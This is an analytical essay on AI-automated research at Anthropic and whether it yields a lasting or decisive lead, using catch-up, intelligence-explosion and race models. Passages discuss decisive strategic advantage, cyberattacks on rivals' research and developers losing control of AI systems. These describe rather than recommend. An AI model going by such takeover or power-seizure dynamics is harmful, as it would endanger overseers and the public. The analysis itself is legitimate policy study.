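Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share falls below half once one counts the growth in computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

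(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour triples and research compute stays the same, progress becomes 1.8 times as fast. If both triple, progress becomes three times as fast. A follower can rent the extra labour but has to pay for the extra compute itself.

Overall progress doubles only if researchers speed up by much more than twofold. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024, though Anthropic thinks this overstates the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, calculates that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, eight times as much code means about 2.8 times as much research output per person (8^0.5). He lowers this to about 2.5 because AI probably helps least with the most important code. If AI also writes longer code for the same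 purpose, the gain could be around twofold. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 2.5-fold gain in labour makes research as a whole only about 1.7 times as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's doubling to the research labour needed to produce it. Capability grows through better software and more training compute, and compute has not been growing faster than before, so software progress must have sped up by perhaps two to three times. If labour and experiments matter equally, the labour required rises with the square of the speed-up, to four to nine times as much. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so even holding the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, guesses that the gain in labour had reached about tenfold by the autumn. In informal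 polls, Anthropic's staff put it at 12-fold, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

Anthropic's models improved between July, when Kwa wrote, and November, when Cotra wrote, but the improvement is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. So even people at METR disagree about how much research labour AI adds.

Outsiders can't settle this question, because Anthropic redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and useful to rivals.

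Anthropic's public statements have also been more cautious than its private ones. In August it said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just below a doubling, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

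### A model of catching up

If the leader speeds up, the effect on its lead depends on how fast the follower improves. The economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps modeled this kind of catching up in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966). In their model, the technology in use improves faster the further it is behind the best available, because more remains to be adopted. Education speeds up adoption.

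A version for AI developers needs two equations, in which L and F are the capabilities of the leader and the follower in points:

leader's progress per month = g

follower's progress per month = r + d × (L − F)

Here g is the leader's pace and r is the pace the follower could manage through its own research alone. The diffusion rate d is the share of the gap the follower closes each month by learning from the leader.

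Let g be 1, r be 0.5 and d be 0.125. A follower that is 10 points behind gains 1.75 points a month, 0.5 from its own research and 1.25 from the leader, so it catches up a little. A follower that is 2 points behind gains only 0.75 and slips back. At a gap of 4 points the follower gains exactly 1 point a month, like the leader, and the gap stays there. In general,

steady gap = (g − r) ÷ d

steady lag = gap ÷ g = (1 − r/g) ÷ d

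| Case | g | r | d | Gap, points | Lag, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 4 | 4 |
| Only the leader's research doubles in speed | 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 12 | 6 |
| Both companies' research doubles | 2 | 1 | 0.125 | 8 | 4 |
| Both double, and the follower also learns twice as fast | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 2 |
| Both double, but the follower sees each advance three months late | 2 | 1 | 0.125 | 14 | 7 |

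The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. If only the leader automates, the gap triples and the lag grows by half, from four months to six. The lag can never exceed 1/d (eight months here), however fast the leader works. If the follower's own research speeds up in proportion, the lag returns to four months, but the gap is still twice its original size.

Automation might also change d. A follower could use AI agents to test guesses about what the leader has done, as in the fourth case. In the last case, the leader keeps each advance to itself for three months before rivals can learn from it. The lag is steady both before and after this change, but it is exactly three months longer afterward.

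When only the leader doubles its pace, the gap takes more than a year to settle. It is about 8 points after six months and 10 after a year, on its way to 12. The lag initially falls from four months to about 3.4, because the leader has covered the most recent points so quickly. It takes five and a half months to return to four, and after a year it is just over five. A lag that holds steady for some months after the leader speeds up is therefore weak evidence that followers are keeping pace. This applies to many of the estimates from the first half of 2026, since Anthropic's acceleration dates from around October 2025.

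A leader might keep accelerating if its research speeds up its later research. In the next example, the leader's research pace doubles every year, and the follower's own research always runs at half that pace.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's pace, points per month | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Gap, points | 4 | 5.8 | 11 | 22 |
| Lag, months | 4 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

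The lag shrinks by a quarter while the gap grows more than fivefold. If the follower's own research kept adding half a point a month, after three years the gap would reach 40 points and the lag would be almost six months.

In this model, the follower can't overtake the leader just by learning from it, because the closer the follower gets, the less it has left to learn. To overtake, it needs a higher r than the leader's g. Whitfill's follower, which takes the leader's third AI model and trains the fourth, is in that position if it can do research with the borrowed AI model at least as fast as the leader does. For that, it would also need chips comparable to the leader's.

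The model also treats d as fixed, which favors followers that are far behind. A developer can fall so far behind that it no longer has the expertise to use the ideas that reach it, or the computing power to benefit from them. The gap would then keep growing instead of leveling off as it does in the model.

### Whether each gain speeds up the next

A steady lead of a few months is valuable, but people who expect automated research to decide the competition think the leader's own results will keep speeding up its progress. In Forethought's paper on a software intelligence explosion, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reduce the question of whether this will happen to how many times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of all the research done so far.

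Call that number s, and assume that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that software twice as efficient provides twice as much research. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/s − 1) times as long as the previous one. If s is 1.2, each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the last, and progress accelerates until something else limits it. If s is 0.8, each takes 19 per cent longer and progress slows down. If s is exactly 1, the pace is constant. A modest change in how quickly ideas get harder to find can therefore determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. Eth and Davidson think the historical evidence favours a value above 1, with a lot of uncertainty.

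Davidson returned to the argument a week after METR's assessment. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into three stages and asks what the new evidence changes at each:

- Better models provide more research labour. Davidson found this link much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate rise in scores had brought a large increase in labour.
- More labour makes for more research in total. Here he changed his mind less. A speed-up of about two without a matching speed-up in compute growth counts against economists who expected a shortage of experiments to cancel the gains at once, but the shortage could still appear later.
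- More research produces better models. The evidence at this stage is a little stronger than before, since some recent progress came from an easier path, such as reinforcement learning, rather than from more effort.

He concludes that an explosion has become more likely but "still could go either way". Full automation would make AI progress two to three times faster even if it never accelerated beyond that.

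Cotra is more alarmed because, if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Lorica reports that METR likewise found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't examine the reasons because the bottleneck analysis is redacted. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Informed observers can therefore badly underestimate this process, which is a reason to take fast scenarios seriously, though it doesn't show that they will happen.

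A year of acceleration is a poor test of whether s exceeds 1, because people have so far done much of the research and the companies have kept adding staff and chips. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". Tadepalli's objection applies more strongly here, because if growth in research compute caused half of the speed-up, the feedback loop from AI labour alone is weaker than METR's 80 per cent suggests, and a company that ran out of money for chips would slow down.

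Expert opinion doesn't settle the question either. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. The company researchers see more of the work, but they also have more reason to believe in explosive growth.

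Speeding up research through automation does not by itself give a company a lasting lead, since its followers may get the same speedup a few months later. But the speedup raises the reward for keeping the gains in-house.

### Whether the gains stay in one company

Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, debated this question on a blog in 2008. MIRI later collected the exchange in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Both expected AI to speed up growth enormously at some point, but they disagreed about whether one project would leave everyone else behind or many firms and countries would grow together.

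Yudkowsky expected the gains from self-improvement to stay within one project. He thought intelligence depended on a few deep insights, and that a project that found them could turn its AI to improving itself. Each improvement would make the AI better at finding more, and the project would not have to wait for anyone else. He compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which either dies out or grows rapidly depending on a very small difference in how many neutrons each fission adds. A team only slightly ahead could then cross the critical point first and be far ahead of its rivals within weeks or less.

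Hanson thought that a capable mind needed a huge stock of knowledge and many modest tools rather than a single insight. No team could produce all of that alone, so each would specialise and buy or copy the rest, as companies do. He expected a project that shared and traded to outgrow one that kept to itself. He also pointed to farming and industry, which had each sped up growth earlier in history. The societies that industrialised first gained a great deal, but others copied them and shared in the growth.

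Yudkowsky replied that minds are unlike companies. Two AI systems with different designs might be unable to share what they knew, and a system that could redesign itself would have little need to trade with others.

AI's development has supported each of them on some points. Hanson was right that knowledge would count for more than a secret design. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, nearly all of them use the same basic design, and one can learn from another's outputs through distillation, the kind of exchange that Yudkowsky doubted. Computing costs have also ruled out small, isolated projects. But Yudkowsky came closer on how the strongest systems are built. They are general models, each trained from start to finish inside one company rather than assembled from a market in specialised parts, and they do a growing share of the work on their own successors.

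Hanson's case depends most on trade. So far the leaders do trade, by selling access to their models, but they might stop once the models are valuable mainly for research. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. In the catch-up model, a leader that did this would both lower d and delay what followers could learn.

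Withholding a model from sale has limits as a strategy because sales pay for chips, which matter more to a company whose researchers have become faster. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by ten. By Greenblatt's formula, progress becomes 3.5 times as fast with the same research compute and 4.8 times as fast with twice as much. A leader that gives up half its future chips to keep a model private comes out ahead only if it gains more from the secrecy than it loses from having less compute for experiments. A company that investors will fund without those sales can avoid choosing between secrecy and chips for a while.

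Secrecy also doesn't prevent independent discovery, and similar rivals may automate their own research at about the same time. If the closest follower is another American company with its own strong internal model, its r rises along with the leader's g, and the lag doesn't change. A lasting lead is more plausible against followers that depend on the leader's released models, because withholding those models would lower both d and r for them.

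### Whether a lead of months could be decisive

A temporary lead can still decide a competition if the leader uses it to do something irreversible. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a strategic advantage decisive if it is large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. He argued that whether one project gains such an advantage depends on how long the transition to superintelligence takes compared with the lag between projects. If the transition took days or weeks, the first project would probably finish before any other began. If it took many years, several projects would go through it at the same time. If it took months, either could happen, and METR's findings have led people to discuss roughly this case.

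One way to judge what a few months are worth is to convert them into algorithmic efficiency. At the sixfold annual gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, a lead of four months means that the leader needs 1.8 times less compute for the same result. Faster software progress makes the same four months worth more:

| Pace of software progress | Value of a four-month lead |
|---|---|
| Sixfold a year | 1.8-fold |
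| Twice as fast | 3.3-fold |
| Three times as fast | 6-fold |
| Ten times as fast | about 390-fold |

Davidson's figure of two to three times corresponds to the middle rows. An advantage of that size would be worth a lot of money, but leaders have had similar advantages without shutting out their rivals. MiniMax and Zhipu kept releasing competitive models with a combined computing budget less than a tenth of Anthropic's. But a rival could not make up for the 390-fold disadvantage in the last row by buying chips, and the leader's models would probably be doing things that no follower's model could do. So a lead of months looks decisive mainly if a true software intelligence explosion happens, and not if automation only makes progress a few times faster.

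Even a very large advantage in capability takes time to turn into power, because most of the steps, such as building factories, testing weapons and winning over customers or governments, involve people and physical work. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own, partly because of political reluctance and partly because it had few bombs at first. This is a single case, but it shows that a monopoly on a powerful technology doesn't automatically prevent others from acquiring it.

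Software could be an exception, because an attack on computers needs no factories. A company with a large lead in cyber skills might be able to break into a rival's systems and copy or sabotage its research. Anthropic was about five months ahead of Zhipu in building exploits, and it used that lead to help defenders. This is mildly reassuring, but it shows only what one company chose to do with a modest lead under ordinary laws, and a government with the same lead might choose differently.

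The leader also has to know whether it is ahead and by how much. It can see its own internal models but only the released models of its rivals, a problem shared by outside researchers who measure lags. A company that misjudges its lead may think it has months to spare for safety work when it has weeks, or may hurry when no rival is close.

Outsiders know even less. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see an unchanged trend with a single jump at Mythos Preview. The acceleration became clear only when the internal models were included. Brinsa notes that METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which can be long before the public hears of it. If a lead ever grew from months into something decisive, much of that growth would happen in this interval, while rivals and governments were still judging the race by older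 models.

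## How fast diffusion changes the incentive to race

A company deciding how fast to go weighs the gain from being first against the risks of hurrying. Fast diffusion makes a lead worth less, but it also leaves the leader less time for caution. Economists have studied the first effect since the 1980s, in models of firms whose research spills over to competitors. The best-known models of AI races cover the second effect, the pressure from close rivals, but leave out spillovers.

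### When research also helps the rival

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) presents an influential early model of two firms that sell the same product. Each firm first decides how much research to do, which lowers its production costs, and then how much to produce. If a firm does x units of research and its rival does y, the firm's cost per item falls by x + b × y. The spillover share b runs from 0, where neither firm benefits from the other's research, to 1, where each gets the full benefit. Each additional unit of research costs more than the last, and the parameter k measures how steeply that cost rises.

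The amount of research follows in three steps:

1. For any given levels of research, the model gives each firm's sales. One more unit of research by a firm raises its own sales in proportion to 2 − b and changes its rival's sales in proportion to 2b − 1. The effect on the rival is negative when b is below 0.5, because the firm takes its customers. Above 0.5 it is positive, because the rival's own savings outweigh that loss.
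2. If the firms choose separately, each looks only at its own profit and keeps adding research until another unit would cost as much as it earns. Its effort is (2 − b) ÷ (4.5k − (2 − b)(1 + b)).
3. If they choose their research together but still compete for customers, they count the effect on both firms, which is (2 − b) + (2b − 1), or 1 + b. Each firm's effort is then (1 + b) ÷ (4.5k − (1 + b)²).

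Both formulas give effort per unit of market size, where market size is the highest price any customer would pay minus the cost per item before any research. The table uses k = 2.

| Spillover share | Effort, separate choice | Cost reduction, separate choice | Effort, joint choice | Cost reduction, joint choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 (2/7) | 0.29 (2/7) | 0.13 (1/8) | 0.13 (1/8) |
| 0.5 | 0.22 (2/9) | 0.33 (1/3) | 0.22 (2/9) | 0.33 (1/3) |
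| 1 | 0.14 (1/7) | 0.29 (2/7) | 0.40 (2/5) | 0.80 (4/5) |

When the firms choose separately, full spillover halves each firm's research effort, from 2/7 to 1/7. But each firm's costs still fall by 2/7, because it gets all of its rival's research as well as its own.

Progress is faster with partial spillovers than with no spillovers or complete spillovers. At a spillover share of 0.3, close to what Irwin and Klenow estimated for memory chips, each firm does 12 per cent less research than it would without spillovers, but its costs fall 14 per cent further. So a weaker incentive to do research does not necessarily slow a technology down.

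The effect is larger when firms choose their research levels jointly, and its direction depends on the spillover rate b. When b is below 0.5, an agreement reduces research because the firms stop spending money just to take each other's customers. When b is above 0.5, it increases research because each firm counts the benefit to the other. At full spillover, effort rises from 1/7 to 2/5 and the total cost reduction almost triples. AI companies that pooled their research for profit could therefore speed AI up. To address this problem, *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an intermediary that arranges cooperation between AI laboratories and charges them a fee set to cover the extra risk of catastrophe from faster progress.

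D'Aspremont and Jacquemin treated more research as a benefit. Their model has no accidents, and by their measure of social welfare, firms do too little research under every arrangement. In a 1990 erratum, they corrected their ranking of the arrangements for small spillovers, where firms that choose their research levels separately come closest to the ideal amount. Anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast to be safe would reverse the ranking and prefer the arrangements that produce less research.

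The model also has only one round of research, so it leaves out what happens when a product loses its value and the firm has to replace it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) measures this loss of value for AI models. Over its sample, the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model roughly halved, from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. In the paper's model, that change about doubles the competitive pressure on every company selling a proprietary model, and widens the gap between what new capability is worth to society and what it earns the company that built it. A lower return is a reason to invest less. But a company whose best model goes out of date in months also has to release the next one sooner to keep its customers, which could make it hurry more.

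### When caution costs the leader its place

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can go faster by taking less care. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. If that team's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

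Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a losing team, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.9 and 0.7, and that enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win by choosing just under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the follower cuts its safety. The leader can prevent this by going down to 0.4 itself. The follower would then have to go below 0.2 to win, and it can already expect 0.2 if it stands back. In general,

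leader's safety level = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. If diffusion halves the lead to 0.1, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 per cent. But diffusion may also reduce enmity by making it less bad to lose, because the loser soon gets much of what the winner has. If enmity also halves, to 0.25, the safety level returns to 0.4. By this formula, diffusion makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

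The three also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. The next table applies their formulas to capabilities between 0 and 1.

| Risk of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

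Lower enmity always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Diffusion can add teams by giving newcomers an open-weight model to start from. It can also bring the teams' capabilities closer together, so that differences in safety have more effect on who wins. If the two teams in the first row had capabilities between 0 and 0.5 and everyone knew them, the risk would rise from 67 to 83 per cent.

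In this model, the race is safest when the teams know nothing, even about themselves. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is just behind, has a reason to cut its safety level, whereas a team that knows neither will choose a moderate one. This result depends on each team choosing its safety level once, without being able to respond to the others. The race also ends when the first AI appears, so a team gains nothing from being a close second. Both assumptions suit a sudden breakthrough better than the repeated releases of the past few years.

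### When a follower gambles

In Armstrong and colleagues' public-information case, the leader cuts its safety level far enough to deter the follower from ever taking the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which followers do take such risks. Two states work on a dangerous military technology, and their knowledge of it grows over time, partly by chance. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is completely safe. A disaster is worse for both states than losing the race.

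The follower's behaviour depends on how much it minds losing and on its chances of winning with the technology it already has. The three researchers compare this to runners near the end of a race. A runner who is far behind gives up, but one who is a little behind may be tempted to take a short cut.

Under certain conditions, it is enough to multiply enmity by the chance that the less advanced technology decides the race when a state deploys it:

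- When the product is low, both states wait until the technology is safe.
- At middling values, the follower still waits, but if it catches up both states deploy the weaker version. Catching up makes the race more dangerous.
- When the product is high, the follower deploys at once, although it barely understands the technology. Catching up makes the race safer, because the follower could then get the same performance at a lower risk.

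In one example, the weaker version has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster when a state with more advanced knowledge deploys it. Both states then wait if enmity multiplied by the chance of deciding the race is at most 0.02, as it is when enmity is 0.2 and the chance is 10 per cent.

Diffusion can do the most harm when it is partial. It may bring a distant follower that had given up close enough to the leader that taking risks seems worthwhile. A developer that copies a rival's AI system may also get the capability without the understanding that the rival gained by building it. In the model, complete sharing between hostile states would be safer than partial diffusion, because a follower that knows as much as the leader has less need to take risks.

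The spread of safety research does not always help either. With an enmity of 0.3, both states always deployed their most powerful technology if its risk of disaster was below about 17 per cent. Above about 20 per cent, the follower deployed only if it caught up, and the leader also waited. A discovery that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make each deployment safer but lead to many more of them. Stafford and colleagues found that this is less likely when enmity is high, because hostile states deploy anyway.

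Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those behind chose the unsafe option more often. Participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. The experiment is a better guide to individual decisions than to those of AI companies, which have boards, lawyers and customers to consider.

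### Races between countries

The case for an American race to superintelligence usually assumes that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that this would require a very sudden leap in capability. If AI improved gradually, the gains would spread across borders and other states would stay roughly level. The strongest reason to race therefore belongs to those who expect capabilities to advance much faster than they spread. Katzke and Futerman add that developers are also most likely to lose control of their systems when progress is that rapid.

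The leading state gains little from racing if rivals can steal its research and keep up. But if they can't steal it, they may attack the state's data centres before it wins, because they expect to be at its mercy afterwards. By this argument, diffusion reduces the danger of war as well as the reward for winning.

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p has an expected payoff of 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better if p is above 1/9, so a state needs very little trust in its rival to prefer it.

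That result depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be at least 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back. If it were more than 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Many advocates of racing would presumably give this payoff a high number, because they think a world led by their own country is better than one in which nobody has superintelligence. Fast diffusion lowers the payoff, because a state that races alone soon loses its lead. This can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, where an agreement is much easier to keep.

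They also give an example in which racing is rational. A state believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. If it doesn't build it, there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Racing looks like the smaller risk if being first completely removes the threat from the rival. If the rival could follow within months, and racing removed only half of that threat, the state would face a risk of about 20 per cent either way.

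*Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion. It argues that theft and sabotage make a decisive lead less likely, which should modestly lower the expected benefits of racing.

### Sharing research when everyone faces the same danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models an AI race with full spillover. It follows three laboratories from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

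A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if that month removes enough danger. In Gan's model the required reduction in cumulative hazard per month is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate (the cost of waiting for profits), κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With three laboratories, r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 7.5 per cent and π at a half, the result is about 8.3 per cent a month. Three laboratories that set a single pace for all of them would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25 per cent.

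Part of the difference comes from laboratories competing for the prize. The rest arises because a laboratory that speeds up gets the full benefit of the time it saves but takes into account only a third of the danger it adds.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to get through the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
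| A head start improves the odds half as much | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| A head start does not improve the odds | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Every laboratory publishes its findings at once | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

With instant publication, the three laboratories go exactly as slowly as they would if they had agreed on a common pace. Nobody can get ahead, so competition for the prize disappears. Each laboratory's work also moves all three forward. If one of them does more research, it brings everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as it would have done alone, and it adds a third as much danger. It therefore weighs earlier arrival against danger in the same proportion as it would under an agreement.

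These figures illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group, and Gan set κ so that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research. The model's laboratories also earn nothing from customers along the way, so near-total inactivity looks more attractive than it would to a real company. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe, a common pace lowers it to about 4 per cent, and competition for the prize explains less of the difference.

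Gan's result differs from that of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's older model, in which cooperation under full spillover speeds research up, because the two models assume different effects of additional research on other companies. In the older model it lowers their costs, so companies that take each other into account do more, whereas in Gan's model it mainly exposes them to danger, so they do less. Whether AI companies that pooled their research would speed up or slow down therefore depends on how dangerous they think it is. If they cared only about profit and thought the danger remote, the older model would be the better guide.

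In practice, publication also falls well short of Gan's ideal case. A company that publishes its results three months late gets a three-month head start, which brings back part of the competition. Research that companies keep private has the same effect. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read whatever the laboratories published.

### The prize, the lag and the cost of an accident

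How much diffusion weakens the incentive to race depends on where the profits come from. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can stop development for good. Once one firm has stopped, the other continues only if the percentage increase in its profits from the next step would be larger than the risk of disaster from that step.

Diffusion removes a firm's reward for being ahead of its rival, but not its reward for having better AI. Suppose a step forward raises the firm's profits by 3 per cent, and an equal step by its rival lowers them by 2 per cent. If the firm can keep its progress to itself, it will accept a risk of up to 3 per cent for each step. If everything it learns reaches the rival at once, each step is worth only 1 per cent, so the firm stops much earlier. But if the rival's step lowers the firm's profits by only half a per cent, because customers will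 pay for better AI whoever else has it, each step is still worth 2.5 per cent after full diffusion.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. In the paper's model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and they favour speed more when the same total resources are split among more firms. Diffusion could therefore increase the danger by bringing in more competitors, even as it reduces what each can expect to win.

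Short lags discourage laboratories from trying to build a long lead more than they discourage level laboratories from trying to get slightly ahead of each other. In Gan's model, a 12-month head start over two level rivals raises a laboratory's chance of winning from 33 to 55 per cent, while a three-month head start raises it to only 39 per cent. If rivals always catch up within three months, there is little point in trying to get a year ahead, but the first month of lead is worth as much as before.

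Meanwhile, faster diffusion proportionally shortens the time a leader can spend on caution. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) defines catch-up time as the number of months a leader could halt and still be ahead, which need not equal the lag. In the catch-up model from the previous section, it is ln(g/r) ÷ d months, where g is the leader's pace, r is the follower's own research pace and d is the diffusion rate. In that model's starting position, the lag is four months and the catch-up time is about five and a half. If the follower learned from the leader twice as fast, the catch-up time would be under three months.

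The incentive to race depends on how quickly firms learn of each other's progress, as well as on how quickly methods spread. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and study when both will keep to a safe pace without an outside authority. Restraint is harder to sustain if new capabilities stay hidden until a firm deploys them, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, that information about rivals makes safety harder to sustain. The teams in their model couldn't respond to each other, so knowing that a rival was close only gave them a reason to cut safety. AI companies release models several times a year and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can respond to each other is more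 realistic for now. It would become less realistic if the decisive progress took place in internal models.

Finally, the balance depends on who bears the harm from an accident. A company that would have to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to be careful however close its rivals are. When most of the harm falls on others, its main reason for caution is the danger to itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, the outcome depends on the size of that danger. If the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind they mainly study. If the risk is high, pacing is stable and racing is not. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Stafford and colleagues also looked at accidents that harm only the state responsible. Their main results still held, although a state no longer had a reason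 to hurry to stop its rival from causing a disaster first.

Diffusion can also give dangerous capabilities to less careful developers. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that the follower's safety knowledge grows at half the leader's rate. If so, even a safety-minded leader has a reason to stay ahead, because letting itself be overtaken would leave the most advanced work to a less careful developer.

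The record so far suggests that short leads do not remove the incentive to race. The leading American companies have recently been weeks apart on public benchmarks, yet Anthropic's spending on computing has grown enormously and its research has sped up. Companies may expect automated research to produce longer leads later, or they may profit from better models even without a lead. In either case, as long as most of the harm from an accident would fall on other people, faster diffusion probably shortens the time available for caution more than it reduces the wish to be first.

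## What one company or country gains by slowing down alone

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the American government to help build the means to slow AI down. They wrote that companies and countries faced "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, their view is that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. How far that is true depends on what a company stops doing and how much its rivals rely on it.

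### Four kinds of restraint

A company can stop training new models, limit how much research its models do, keep finished models from customers, or keep its methods secret.

| Restraint | Effect on the company's own progress | Effect on followers |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping training | No new models, though the search for better methods can continue | Slows those that learn from the leader, once they have used up its existing discoveries |
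| Limiting automated research | Slower discovery of new methods | Slows the same followers, but later and by less |
| Withholding release | Little, apart from lost revenue | Slows those that distil the leader's models or use them for research |
| Withholding publication | Almost none | Slows those that rely on the leader's papers |

A company that stops training but keeps buying chips and looking for better methods will progress faster when it resumes, so part of the delay is temporary. To avoid this, it has to slow its research too, which it could do by running fewer AI agents, giving them fewer chips, or using an older model for them.

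Limits on research have to be strict to make much difference. In Gan's model, a laboratory that halves the share of its computing power used for capability research takes 22.1 months instead of 18 to get from automated machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts. The delay is small because halving research computing cuts the speed of research by much less than half, and the laboratory's stock of chips keeps growing.

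Withholding models or papers restrains rivals more than the company that does it. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which it had no plans to sell. Its staff used the model heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Trailing rivals could not distil it or use it for research, so the decision probably widened Anthropic's lead. Stopping training while still selling the best model is a weak restraint, because rivals can keep using that model to catch up.

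### How much time a pause buys

A leader can pause for longer than its lead if the follower gets some of its progress by learning from the leader, as the earlier catch-up model shows. The common assumption that a company four months ahead can pause for only four months is right only if the follower needs no help from the leader.

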